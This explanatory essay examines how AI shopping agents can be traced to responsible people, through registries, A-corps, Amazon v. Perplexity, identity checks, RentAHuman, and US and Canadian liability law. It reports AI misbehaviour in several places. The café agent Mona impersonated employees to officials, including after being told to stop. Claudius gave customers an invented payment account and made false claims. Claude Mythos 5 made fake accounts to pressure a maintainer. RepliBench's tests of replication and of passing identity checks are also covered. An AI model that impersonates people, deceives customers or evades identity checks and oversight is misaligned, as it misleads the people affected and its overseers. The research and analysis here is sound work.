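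On 6 September 2026, Ant International, the group's global payments arm, announced that it had begun working with Mastercard and Visa on a shared framework that would let card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces recognise one another's trusted agents. They are working through an industry platform convened by Singapore's central bank. Gordon cites a McKinsey estimate that agents could handle as much as $5 trillion in consumer spending by 2030. But the announcement doesn't show that a shop can yet recognise an agent that another network has vetted.

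### Registering each agent to a person

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who gave the permission had the authority to do so. An intern at the printer company might know the password but have no right to buy anything. If the intern delegated a purchase to an agent, every signature could still pass the shop's checks.

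Governments had to build identity systems for people and firms, and nothing similar exists for AI agents. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that the Qin dynasty imposed surnames on its population as early as the fourth century BCE to make it easier to collect taxes and conscript labour. Firms must likewise register with a state to sue and be sued in its courts, which makes others more willing to contract with them.

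As one remedy, Hadfield and Koh consider requiring people to register any agent that makes contracts. The registration would name a human or an organisation legally accountable for everything the agent does. This would turn the four-step argument into a legal duty, so nobody would have to infer who is responsible from whose card the agent used.

Hadfield and Koh see difficulties with holding owners liable for what their agents do. Few areas of law hold people liable for events they could neither foresee nor avoid, and even strict liability for defective products has exceptions. The law of agency also limits a principal's liability for unauthorised acts. These limits matter more as instructions become vaguer. An owner can foresee most of what might go wrong when asking an agent to buy one printer, but not much of it when telling the agent to "go make $1 million".

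Blycha and colleagues take a stricter view of foreseeability. They cite published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions, and argue that anyone who deploys an agent now knows, or ought to know, that this can happen. The law often asks whether a person could foresee the kind of harm, rather than exactly how it would happen. Their argument seems right for common failures, such as ordering too many printers. It is less convincing when an agent commits a crime its owner had never heard of, and the owner is more likely to escape liability in that case.

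Their own design would also use a registry, which would record each AI system as a legal object linked to one or more identified people or organisations. It would attach a machine-readable legal document that software would consult while the agent acts. The responsible person could withdraw the agent's authority with what Blycha and colleagues call a legal kill switch. They think such tools would also help people manage and insure against liability. If the law imposed strict liability without these tools, the size of the risk could put people off using agents at all.

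A registry could also record how agents behave. Hadfield and Koh ask whether one accidental breach of contract should put an agent on a permanent blacklist, and warn that agents might erase or falsify their records. Blacklisting is also harder to enforce because a user could easily discard a blacklisted agent and start another. The record would have to be attached to the registered person, who would then have a reason to choose agents carefully.

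### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that AIs would run and identifiable humans would own. It would be a legal person like any other company. Unlike Bayern's memberless companies, it would need human owners, and whoever formed it would have to disclose them. A change of ownership would take effect only after it appeared in the public record, as with land.

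The owner would give an AI manager the A-corp's master key to sign for the company. The manager could also issue tokens with narrower powers to other AIs. In one example, one instance may inspect network settings but not change them, and another may authorise purchases of up to $100. A public registry would hold the information needed to verify these signatures, and could also publish the limits. The printer shop's software would consult the registry in a fraction of a second, much as a browser checks that a website is genuine. If an instance with a $500 limit tried to spend $16,000, the check would fail.

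If the master key itself signed for forty printers, the A-corp would owe the money. It couldn't argue that one of its AIs had exceeded its authority, because the law would recognise only the company. Arbel and colleagues would normally limit the owners' losses to their stake in the company, but courts could reach their personal assets in cases such as fraud or inadequate funding. So an A-corp with $1,000 in the bank could be a worse debtor than the printer company's owner, who would probably owe the full price under the present rules on tools. The shop would mainly benefit from knowing, before it shipped anything, which company it was dealing with.

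Some businesses might adopt A-corps voluntarily, since a seller that gives credit wants somebody it can sue. Arbel and colleagues don't think voluntary adoption would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle never chose to deal with its operator. An agent can lie about which A-corp it belongs to. A money launderer may prefer not to know, and an ordinary shop may find it cheaper not to ask.

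They would therefore eventually make registration compulsory for AIs that take significant actions in public, and require businesses and platforms to check the credentials of the agents they deal with. A business that failed to check might share liability for any resulting harm. Unregistered agents might lose access to the legitimate financial system, and anyone who presented false credentials could face civil or criminal penalties. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and health care.

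This proposal is much further from use than the payment schemes. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the registry doesn't exist, but note that websites and email systems already use the necessary technology. They see Wyoming's and Tennessee's DAO laws as a precedent for companies that rely on software for management, but wouldn't build A-corps on a blockchain. Blockchains make it easier to act anonymously and without the state, and an A-corp is meant to do the opposite.

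### Amazon v. Perplexity

A lawsuit over a shopping agent shows why a company might not want its agent to be recognisable. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. The assistant does this with the user's permission but without Amazon's.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use Amazon's store, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string", text that identifies software to a website, that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. It alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past Amazon's technical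 barriers, according to the legal commentary site Mondaq. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken both laws and ordered it to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the order during Perplexity's appeal and then overturned it on 4 August.

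The appeals court's reasoning depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read "whoever" as meaning a person. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon, using the assistant as a tool.

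A federal appeals court attributed an AI agent's actions to its user, which supports the view that somebody is always responsible. But the ruling doesn't help Amazon identify which visitors are agents. The court also thought that Amazon's interpretation of hacking laws could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. Civil liberties groups had similar misgivings about using the laws this way. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* records that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's interpretation.

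The ruling is narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote. Ropes & Gray think the result might differ for an agent that contacts a website's servers directly. That could matter for Muse, which runs on a virtual computer in the cloud rather than on its user's machine.

Amazon can also still enforce its terms of service, and contract law can work where hacking law doesn't. The Ninth Circuit ruled that hiQ's collection of public data from LinkedIn was not unauthorised access, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. A shop could therefore write a duty to identify agents into its terms and sue users or developers who ignored it.

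In August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). By 21 September, Amazon had taken Perplexity back to court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon now accuses Perplexity of falsely telling the Ninth Circuit that its servers did not contact Amazon's directly. If the evidence shows that they did, the ruling would lose its main factual basis.

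The user's permission settles whom the agent acts for, but not whether the shop has to accept the agent. Amazon can cite security as a reason to refuse agents, though it also earns money from advertisements that an agent may skip. Perplexity had an equally commercial reason not to label its assistant, since Amazon would have blocked it. An identifier that helps an investigator trace a purchase also makes the agent easier to block, so developers may avoid identifiers even when they have nothing to hide from investigators.

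### Credentials in a false name

All of these designs start from an identity check, and none of them can correct a mistake in it. Suppose a thief opens a bank account in a stranger's name with a forged passport. The bank vouches for its new customer, the thief signs a delegation token and a mandate, and the agent buys the printer. The shop's software finds every signature valid, and they all lead to the stranger. An A-corp would have the same problem if the owner on the register were a nominee like Lu Zhang.

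The stranger might even be worse off than a victim of ordinary card fraud, because a signed mandate looks like strong evidence of consent.

Defenders of these designs can reply that they work much better against thieves who take over a genuine customer's account. Such a thief would need the customer's phone and fingerprint as well as the card number. Even when the original identity was false, the signatures would link all the purchases made with the same key, giving investigators more to follow than a set of unconnected card payments. Once the stranger complained, the bank could cancel every credential in that name at once.

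The reply is less persuasive when the account holder is a paid helper. A helper like Christina Chapman could scan a fingerprint whenever an agent needed approval. The mandate would be valid and would name a real person, but that person would have approved the purchase for somebody else.

### Privacy and unregistered agents

Registration can also reduce the owner's privacy. If an A-corp presents the same number with every purchase, sellers can combine their records and learn a good deal about its owner. Arbel and colleagues reply that a seller needs to know only which A-corp it is dealing with. They compare this to a card payment, where the bank knows who the cardholder is but normally reveals it only under legal process.

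This reply is hard to reconcile with their own plan for public ownership records. If anyone can search those records, a shop that knows the A-corp's number can look up its owner. The registry could keep the names confidential, but then anyone harmed by an agent would need legal help just to find out whom to sue.

Open models raise a different problem, because anyone can download one, run it on their own computer, and modify it. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that not every developer will train models to identify themselves, and that users may remove such training. They cite a version of OpenAI's open model from which volunteers had removed most of the safeguards.

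Their answer is to make the other party to each transaction check that the agent is registered. An unregistered agent still needs computing power and goods, but any company that sold it either would risk penalties. They describe an agent without a well-funded A-corp as "effectively unbanked". It might run on a computer its user already owns, but it would struggle to buy anything more.

This works only if the seller knows the customer is an AI. The proposal puts no new burden on people who shop for themselves, so an unregistered agent can avoid the checks by passing as a person. It needs only a browser and somebody's card details, and Muse can already fill in a checkout form much as a person would. Shops could prevent this by making every customer prove they are human, but people would then face the identity checks the proposal was supposed to spare them.

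A partial system could still be useful. If most honest agents carried a credential, a fraud filter could treat automated behaviour without one as a warning sign. Banks would probably act on that warning before a $16,000 transfer, since they already examine large payments. A shop selling a $400 printer would have less reason to act on it, because it would lose a sale with every false alarm.

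## Whether an agent can get money and goods without a willing person

A shop that never finds out its customer is an AI will sell to any agent that can pay and supply an address. Defenders and critics of the four-step argument disagree about how much human help an agent needs to do this. Defenders picture an owner who has given the agent a card, while critics think a stolen name, a company with no members or a crypto wallet could take the owner's place.

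A person who helps an agent get money or goods may know what it is doing and agree to it, as the owner of the printer company does. A person may also help without understanding what the agent is doing, for example by taking in a parcel for a buyer they have never met. In a third case, the agent may manage without human help. Most of the real-world evidence comes from agents whose owners knew and agreed, although news reports often describe these agents as if they had managed alone.

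### Businesses that Andon Labs handed to agents

Andon Labs, a startup, tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run. In 2025, it set up a small shop in the office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius decided what to stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Andon's employees filled the fridge. Andon also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius, so the agent never had to persuade an outside supplier to accept it as a customer.

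Some of Claudius's mistakes involved an account and a body it didn't have. Customers paid through Venmo, a payment app, but for a time Claudius told them to send money to an account it had made up. It claimed to have gone in person to sign a contract at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*. It also promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

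A follow-up post, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with newer models. Claudius could now compare suppliers in a web browser, and money-losing weeks became rare. But Anthropic still gave it no way to pay, so that it would always check with a human before buying anything.

The founders of Andon's next shop, a San Francisco convenience store called Andon Market, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave their agent, Luna, a debit card. According to *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, they then only observed. Luna chose the goods, found painters, interviewed applicants and hired staff.

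In April 2026, Andon opened a café in Stockholm with an agent called Mona in charge. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) reported that Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and set up accounts with wholesalers.

| | Project Vend | Andon Market | Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Anthropic's office | The founders signed a three-year lease | Andon Labs signed the lease |
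| Money for purchases | A human had to agree to each purchase | A debit card on an account the founders had funded | A starting stake of 300,000 kronor |
| Physical work | Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge | Two full-time Andon Labs employees | Baristas on Andon Labs' payroll |

Axel Backlund, one of Andon Labs' two founders, said in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* that he and his co-founder had signed the shop's lease. Luna, the shop's AI agent, picked the workers, but Andon Labs legally employs them, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes the same arrangement at a café in Stockholm. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice on the shop's website, credits Andon with providing "a real lease, real employees,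 real consequences".

The other founder, Lukas Petersson, told Fortune that these businesses run without a single human decision-maker. That may be nearly true of the daily decisions, but the founders had already made the decisions that a landlord or a bank cares about, in their own names. The shops are strong evidence that an agent with somebody's money and legal identity can do much of a manager's job, including buying stock that nobody has approved. Nobody asked Luna to try to get the lease or the bank account alone, so the shops are no evidence that it could have.

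Results are mixed on whether an agent could earn enough to support itself. By June, the Stockholm café run by the AI agent Mona had lost almost 94% of its starting funds, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Much of the early spending went on one-time setup costs, and the agent has since moved to a newer model, so the loss is a poor guide to what agents could earn in December 2026.

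Mona had some success in getting strangers to pay. One customer paid $952 for vouchers for 300 coffees, and a startup paid $317 to rename a pastry for three months. These payments went to a business that already had an owner. Persuading someone to pay isn't enough if the money has nowhere to go, as with the Venmo account Claudius invented.

### Mona's emails to the licensing officials

The café's agent, Mona, also used real people's identities without their consent. PYMNTS reported that it wrote to Stockholm's alcohol licensing department posing as an Andon employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human name faster. After Andon told it to stop, it did the same under another employee's name.

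Signing an email with someone else's name takes no skill, but the incident matters as evidence of what agents will do. Nobody had instructed Mona to impersonate anyone, and it did so only to get a quicker reply about a licence. That makes Knobel's story of a shoe-designing agent that impersonates a human to open a bank account a little less far-fetched, though a bank would ask for more than a signed email.

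Documented cases in which a real identity check stopped an agent are hard to find. Mona avoided such a check when applying for the café's outdoor seating permit. According to Andon's account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), the police website didn't require BankID, the electronic identity that Swedish banks issue to their customers. The police returned the first application because it included a sketch of a street Mona had never seen. If the site had required BankID, Mona would presumably have had to ask a colleague to sign in.

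Such checks may stop agents more often than the few known cases suggest. Andon supplied the accounts its agents needed, and a developer whose agent fails to open a bank account has little reason to announce it. Successes get more publicity. Manfred's makers announced that it had a company but didn't disclose whose details were on the forms.

### RepliBench and the identity check

Researchers can test in a laboratory whether an agent can do for itself what Andon's founders did for their agent. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published *RepliBench*, a set of tests of whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet and stay outside human control. A system that did this would have to pay for the computers it ran on, so some of the tests concern money and accounts.

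RepliBench contains 20 evaluations made up of 65 tasks, which cover four abilities:

- obtaining a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- running copies on new computers
- getting money or computing power
- keeping access to those computers

The institute ran the tests in a closed environment and simulated outside services, such as payment processors and cloud providers, where it could. One task was to sign up for Amazon's cloud service, with simulated email and text-message checks. Another was to get past a simple KYC check using a fabricated identity.

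All seven models the institute tested failed the identity check completely. They did much better at other ways of getting resources. They could navigate cloud providers' websites and handle cryptocurrency, and they had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. The institute concluded that the models would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system "without human enablers".

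AI image generators had improved after the tests, and the institute predicted that scores on the identity check would rise substantially as developers released new models.

The zero may also reflect unwillingness as well as inability. Across RepliBench, some models noticed they were in a simulation and refused to continue, and others skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious. A model that could have passed the check but declined to try would have scored the same as one that couldn't.

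In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time. These rates combine results from simplified replication tasks, so they don't measure how often a model passes identity checks. If one of the 11 evaluations were an identity check and all counted equally, a model could fail it every time and still score as high as 91%.

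Among the stages of replication, the top models in the third quarter of 2025 did best on simplified versions of getting computing power and money, and worst on starting copies of themselves and keeping them running. An agent that only has to buy a printer needs the abilities they were best at. The institute still thought the models unlikely to replicate under real conditions, partly because they would have to complete many steps in a row without anyone noticing.

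As of December 2026, RepliBench's result of zero is 20 months old, and models have improved a great deal since. The institute also had good reasons for its prediction, so relying on a simple automated check to stop a current model would be unwise.

Agents can create other kinds of accounts. In a July 2026 test, according to the institute's own report that October, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 made fake online accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. But a website typically asks a new user for little more than an email address and, unlike a bank, has no legal duty to find out who they are.

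### Where a real bank differs from the simulation

RepliBench simulated only a single check, while a real bank uses several. The bank may compare an applicant's details with a credit bureau's files, and a convincing passport image doesn't create a credit history. The bank also monitors the account for suspicious transactions after it opens. An agent that passed the simulated check might therefore still fail to open a real account, or lose it within a week.

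A simulation can also make the agent's task harder than it would be in practice. RepliBench's models had to invent an identity, but a real agent might have a real person's details, perhaps because its owner supplied them for something else. The agent might also look for the least careful firm. The company-formation experiments suggest this would help, since about a tenth of emails received an offer that required no identification.

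A test also needs far more than 70 attempts to show that a persistent applicant would fail. Suppose each of the seven models tried the check ten times and failed every time. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 4% would still produce 70 failures in a row about 6% of the time (0.96⁷⁰ ≈ 0.06), so the test couldn't firmly exclude a rate that high. Yet at that rate, an applicant who could apply to 57 banks would have a 90% chance of getting at least one account. The true rate in 2025 was probably far below 4%, because many of the fake documents were crude.

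RepliBench's other scores count a model as successful if at least one of ten attempts works. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations by this measure. If attempts are independent, a model can do that with a success rate of only about 7% per attempt. That rate is too low for a company to trust an agent with its money, but it might be enough for someone who needs just one bank account.

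Findley and colleagues learned how banks respond to shell companies by writing to thousands of banks. In a similar experiment, agents could apply for accounts at real banks that had agreed to take part but hadn't warned their staff. This would tell us more about whether an agent can open an account than another simulated check would. The experiment would have to use each bank's ordinary process, including whatever happens in the weeks after the account opens.

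Buying computing time with cryptocurrency doesn't involve a bank or a physical delivery. Models from early 2025 could already handle the payment, so current models with a funded wallet can probably make such a purchase without human help.

Getting the first coins without a willing owner is harder. The agent could try to earn them or persuade someone to send them. A donor who believed a false story might send money without understanding what they were helping. Simulated donors in RepliBench sometimes gave money, but they had nothing to lose, so this doesn't show how often real people would give.

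### Getting a parcel through the door

The printer needs a delivery address, and some parcels also need somebody there to sign or to prove their age.

The person who accepts a delivery need not have ordered the goods, paid for them or agreed to help an AI agent. The receptionist who signs for a printer and the driver who brings it both help the buyer without knowing who the buyer is. When wine is delivered, proof of age establishes only that the person accepting it is old enough.

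Mona's trouble with deliveries was about access, not identity, because the café had a real address and a supplier willing to deliver, but a human still had to open the door. Nextgov reported that Mona arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no door code, no key and no way to leave the boxes. PYMNTS describes an emergency grocery order, possibly the same one, that also arrived at 5 a.m., so a barista who wasn't meant to be working that day had to take it in.

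An agent therefore depends on people to get physical goods, but most of them don't need to know anything about the agent. The barista could tell an investigator exactly which AI had ordered the groceries and which company owned it, while a neighbour who took in a parcel as a favour might remember nothing about it except its size.

According to Andon's post on the café, Mona also asked the baristas to buy supplies on their way to work with their own credit cards. A shop that sold them napkins would have had a barista's name on the payment and no sign that software had chosen the napkins. The baristas at least knew the request came from Mona, and Andon could reimburse them.

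### RentAHuman

An agent can try to hire people through RentAHuman, a marketplace that Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched on 1 February 2026. AI agents use it to hire people for tasks such as making deliveries and taking photographs. Workers list their skills and rates, and the site pays them in cryptocurrency once they finish, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. An agent can search for workers, post a task and manage the payment through a software connection, without opening the website.

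The agent normally has a willing person or firm behind it too. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent, and the Law Isn’t Ready* (2026) notes that the agent usually works for a company or a developer. The platform needs someone to fund the payments, but the worker may never find out who.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined the 303 task listings that were publicly visible on 20 February in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. Posters had used the ordinary website for 204 of them and software connections for the other 99, about a third. Autonomous agents may have posted more or fewer than 99 of the listings, because a person can post through a software connection and an agent can operate the website through a browser.

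Some accounts look automated. The busiest account with an agent connection posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, and used "Claude" as one of its names. This suggests software submitted the listings, but a human could still have decided what to ask for.

Workers had no reliable way to tell whether a human or an agent had posted a job. The site's data labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 posted through software connections. Workers also saw only the task, not its purpose. In one listing, an agent account posted a job to hand a particular item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. A courier who accepted it might have known nothing else about it.

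Many workers have signed up to the platform, but there is less evidence that it is useful to agents. It reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks and more than 776,000 by July, though signing up is free. Mehta and Deshkumar counted 12,049 places for workers across the listings. They give two conflicting totals for the number filled, both less than 3%. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no worker on record.

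Reporters had similar experiences. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a journalist who had done plenty of casual work before earned nothing in two days. In *Rent-a-Human*, Landes mentions a $40 parcel pickup that attracted 30 applicants but remained undone. A researcher on the February study applied for a small social media task, completed it and submitted proof, but got no reply or payment.

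All of this comes from the site's first weeks, and the site may work better now. *RentAHuman*, a page from the startup's investor Y Combinator, describes live projects that include an AI-managed laundromat, but a company's own examples are weak evidence of how often agents get what they ask for.

The early failures seem to have happened because requesters didn't choose a worker and pay, rather than because too few people were willing to help. Thirty people wanted the $40 parcel job, and the typical listing attracted 29 applications. If requesters were the problem, an agent with money and a little persistence could probably find someone to collect a printer. It could also use an ordinary job site, as Luna did to hire the shop's staff, although Luna had a company to put on the contract.

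This makes the failed identity check in RepliBench less reassuring, because an agent that can't pass as a person may be able to pay one to help. The institute concluded that models would struggle with banks unless humans helped them, and the median offer for a human's help on this public website was $25. Mehta and Deshkumar classed some of the listings as account or identity fraud, and people had applied for those too.

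The same applies to the printer. A worker could buy it with their own card, receive it at home and post it on, in exchange for cryptocurrency. Agents have hired people, paid in cryptocurrency and arranged deliveries, but in Andon's businesses, where it is clear who was involved, a company backed the agent throughout. Combining these steps with no person or company backing the agent would take a more capable agent and a worker who trusted a stranger to repay $400. The worker would be willing in that they had agreed to buy a printer for somebody, but they might not know that they were buying it for an AI agent, or whether any human had asked the agent for one.

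## Whether the named person can be made to answer

A worker who uses their own card to buy a printer for an agent leaves a real name in the bank's records. How useful that name is depends on whether the aim is to trace the person, hold them liable or deter them. A person is traceable if an investigator can follow the purchase back to them, and liable if a court would convict them or order them to pay. They are deterred if the risk of prison or of having to pay made them more careful beforehand. A victim of identity theft is easy to trace but owes nothing. An owner with $300 in the bank may be liable for $60,000 but have little reason to worry about it.

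The named person can be held accountable only if the claimant can find them, a court has power over them, and they have money or property that the court can take. For most kinds of liability, the claimant must also prove that the named person was at fault. Debts under a contract are the main exception. A shop that sells a printer only has to show that the named person ordered it, however careful that person was. But a stranger whom the agent harms has no contract to rely on, so they usually have to prove fault.

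### One harmful purchase and five names

Suppose the small company that bought the printer sells flowers, and its agent is assigned to win customers from a rival florist. The agent pays $400 to a website that floods other people's internet connections with traffic. The attack takes the rival offline and disables the controls of its cold room, and $60,000 of flowers spoil. The payment is in one person's name, and the table shows the likely results under US law for five people it might be.

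| Person named on the payment | The rival's claim for $60,000 | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| An owner who told the agent to buy the attack | Liable for the whole loss | Guilty of intentionally damaging a computer, with up to ten years in prison |
| An owner who told the agent to "do whatever it takes" and never checked on it | Liable if a reasonable owner would have foreseen this sort of harm and prevented it | Probably no crime, because the owner didn't intend any damage |
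| Someone who lent a card and login to a brother, whose agent bought the attack | Usually not liable, unless they had reason to expect misuse | No crime without knowledge, but possibly an accomplice if they knew |
| A victim of identity theft | Not liable | No crime |
| A worker hired online, who believed the client was testing its own website | Liable only if a reasonable person would have seen through the story | No crime if the worker really believed it |

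The $400 is a separate debt. The lender and the worker will probably each owe it to their card company, because the lender let somebody else use their card and the worker used their own.

In all five cases the payment leads to a real person, but the rival can count on a judgment only against the owner who ordered the attack. The brother and whoever deceived the worker are better defendants than the people on the record, if the rival can find them. The company that built the agent is more likely to have $60,000, so the rival might also sue it.

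France might treat an agent's owner more harshly. Under article 1242 of its Civil Code, whoever has a thing in their keeping is liable for the damage it causes, even without fault. It is unsettled whether software counts as a thing under this rule, but if French courts applied the rule to AI agents, even a careful owner would have to pay. A victim of identity theft would still not have to pay. In a 1941 case about a stolen car that killed a man, France's highest court held that the owner was no longer the car's keeper, because the thief had its use, direction and control.

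### Negligence and knowledge

To win against the careless owner, the rival has to show that the owner owed the rival a duty of reasonable care, breached that duty, and caused the loss by doing so. A principal can be negligent in choosing or supervising a human helper, and a court can ask much the same about software without deciding whether it is legally an agent. For example, the court can ask whether the owner picked a product with a record of breaking rules, or let it spend money on anything.

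American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unsupervised agent has a 2% chance each year of making a purchase that does $60,000 of damage. A filter that checks each purchase cuts the chance to 0.5%, so the expected damage falls by $900 a year, from $1,200 to $300. If the filter costs $500 a year, an owner who does without it looks negligent. If it costs $2,000, the owner could reasonably do without it, and the injured party would bear the loss even though everyone knows whose agent caused it.

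The rival might have had a stronger claim if a human sales manager had bought the attack. Employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong, and a court might well decide that an attack meant to increase sales falls within that scope. But software can't commit a legal wrong, so its owner can be liable only for their own conduct. In contract law, treating a program as a tool can leave its owner worse off than using a human assistant would, but here it can leave the victim worse off, which is the result Ayres and Balkin wanted to prevent.

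Criminal law usually requires more than carelessness. The federal offence that fits the attack covers a person who knowingly sends a program, code or command to a computer and intentionally causes damage, so it doesn't cover an owner who never imagined an attack. An owner who ordered the attack can be convicted even though the agent placed the order, because federal law also punishes anyone who wilfully causes another to do the criminal act.

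Deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the person must have believed there was a high probability that a fact was true and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A worker who suspects an attack and asks the client not to explain the payment might meet that test. An owner who switches off an agent's logs after seeing signs of something illegal might also meet it. Merely failing to read the logs wouldn't be enough.

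A few offences, mostly regulatory ones such as selling contaminated food, don't require knowledge. For most others, an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human had intended it, and nobody would be guilty. Better records can't change that, because in this case the records already identify the right person.

### Air Canada's chatbot and California's AB 316

A defendant might even argue that the AI caused the harm and no human is to blame. The best-known case is Canadian. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the airline did not accept claims after travel, according to a page linked from the same answer. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused a partial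 refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

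Many accounts report that Air Canada called the chatbot a "separate legal entity", but the phrase is Rivers's summary of what the airline's argument amounted to. Air Canada didn't explain the argument or provide any information about how the chatbot worked. The decision sensibly rejected a weak defence, but as a small-claims ruling it doesn't bind other courts. It also offers little guidance on the harder cases in the table, because Air Canada was easy to find, within the tribunal's reach and able to pay.

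California has since ruled out the defence by statute. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, they may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, acknowledged that no defendant was known to have used this defence successfully, and its only example of an attempt was Air Canada's. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology lobby group, feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about the AI, including evidence that the harm was unforeseeable. The final version expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability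 and the fault of others.

That makes AB 316 a smaller change than it may sound. Baker Botts, a law firm, describes the ban as "narrow but targeted". The florist's owner can't avoid liability in a Californian court just by saying that the agent acted by itself, but the statute doesn't make anyone liable who was not at fault. The owner can still argue that no reasonable person would have expected an agent to buy an attack, and the rival still has to prove every part of its claim.

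### Regulation E and money that an agent sends

The person named on an account may also be the one who lost money. The main federal protection is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which Regulation E implements. It covers debit cards, payment apps and online transfers, but only from accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. It doesn't cover the flower company's business account, so suppose the owner has instead given an agent the login to a personal account.

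A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the loss is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised transfers. A later report can raise the limit to $500. If the consumer waits more than 60 days after a statement shows an unauthorised transfer, there is no limit on liability for losses that an earlier report would have prevented. The bank can hold the consumer liable for any of these amounts only if it has first told the consumer about this liability and whom to notify, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*.

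All of this depends on the transfer being unauthorised. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that administers the regulation, defines an unauthorised transfer in its guidance, *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, as one that a person other than the consumer starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. But if the consumer "furnished" the card or password to someone, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make them.

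The exception applies even if the helper does more than you allowed. An older version of the official commentary, *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, uses the example of a family member or co-worker. If you give your cousin a debit card to withdraw $50 and they withdraw $500, you bear the loss. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, takes the same view of AI, that a consumer who gives an agent payment credentials has presumptively authorised what it does with them, even beyond what the consumer intended.

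The definition fits AI agents awkwardly because an agent isn't a person. A court could treat the transfer as the consumer's own act, using a tool, or as an act of the company that runs the agent, to which the consumer furnished the password. If the agent misread an instruction, the bank would probably win under either reading. Arguing that no person made the transfer wouldn't help the consumer, because the definition requires a person other than the consumer to have started it.

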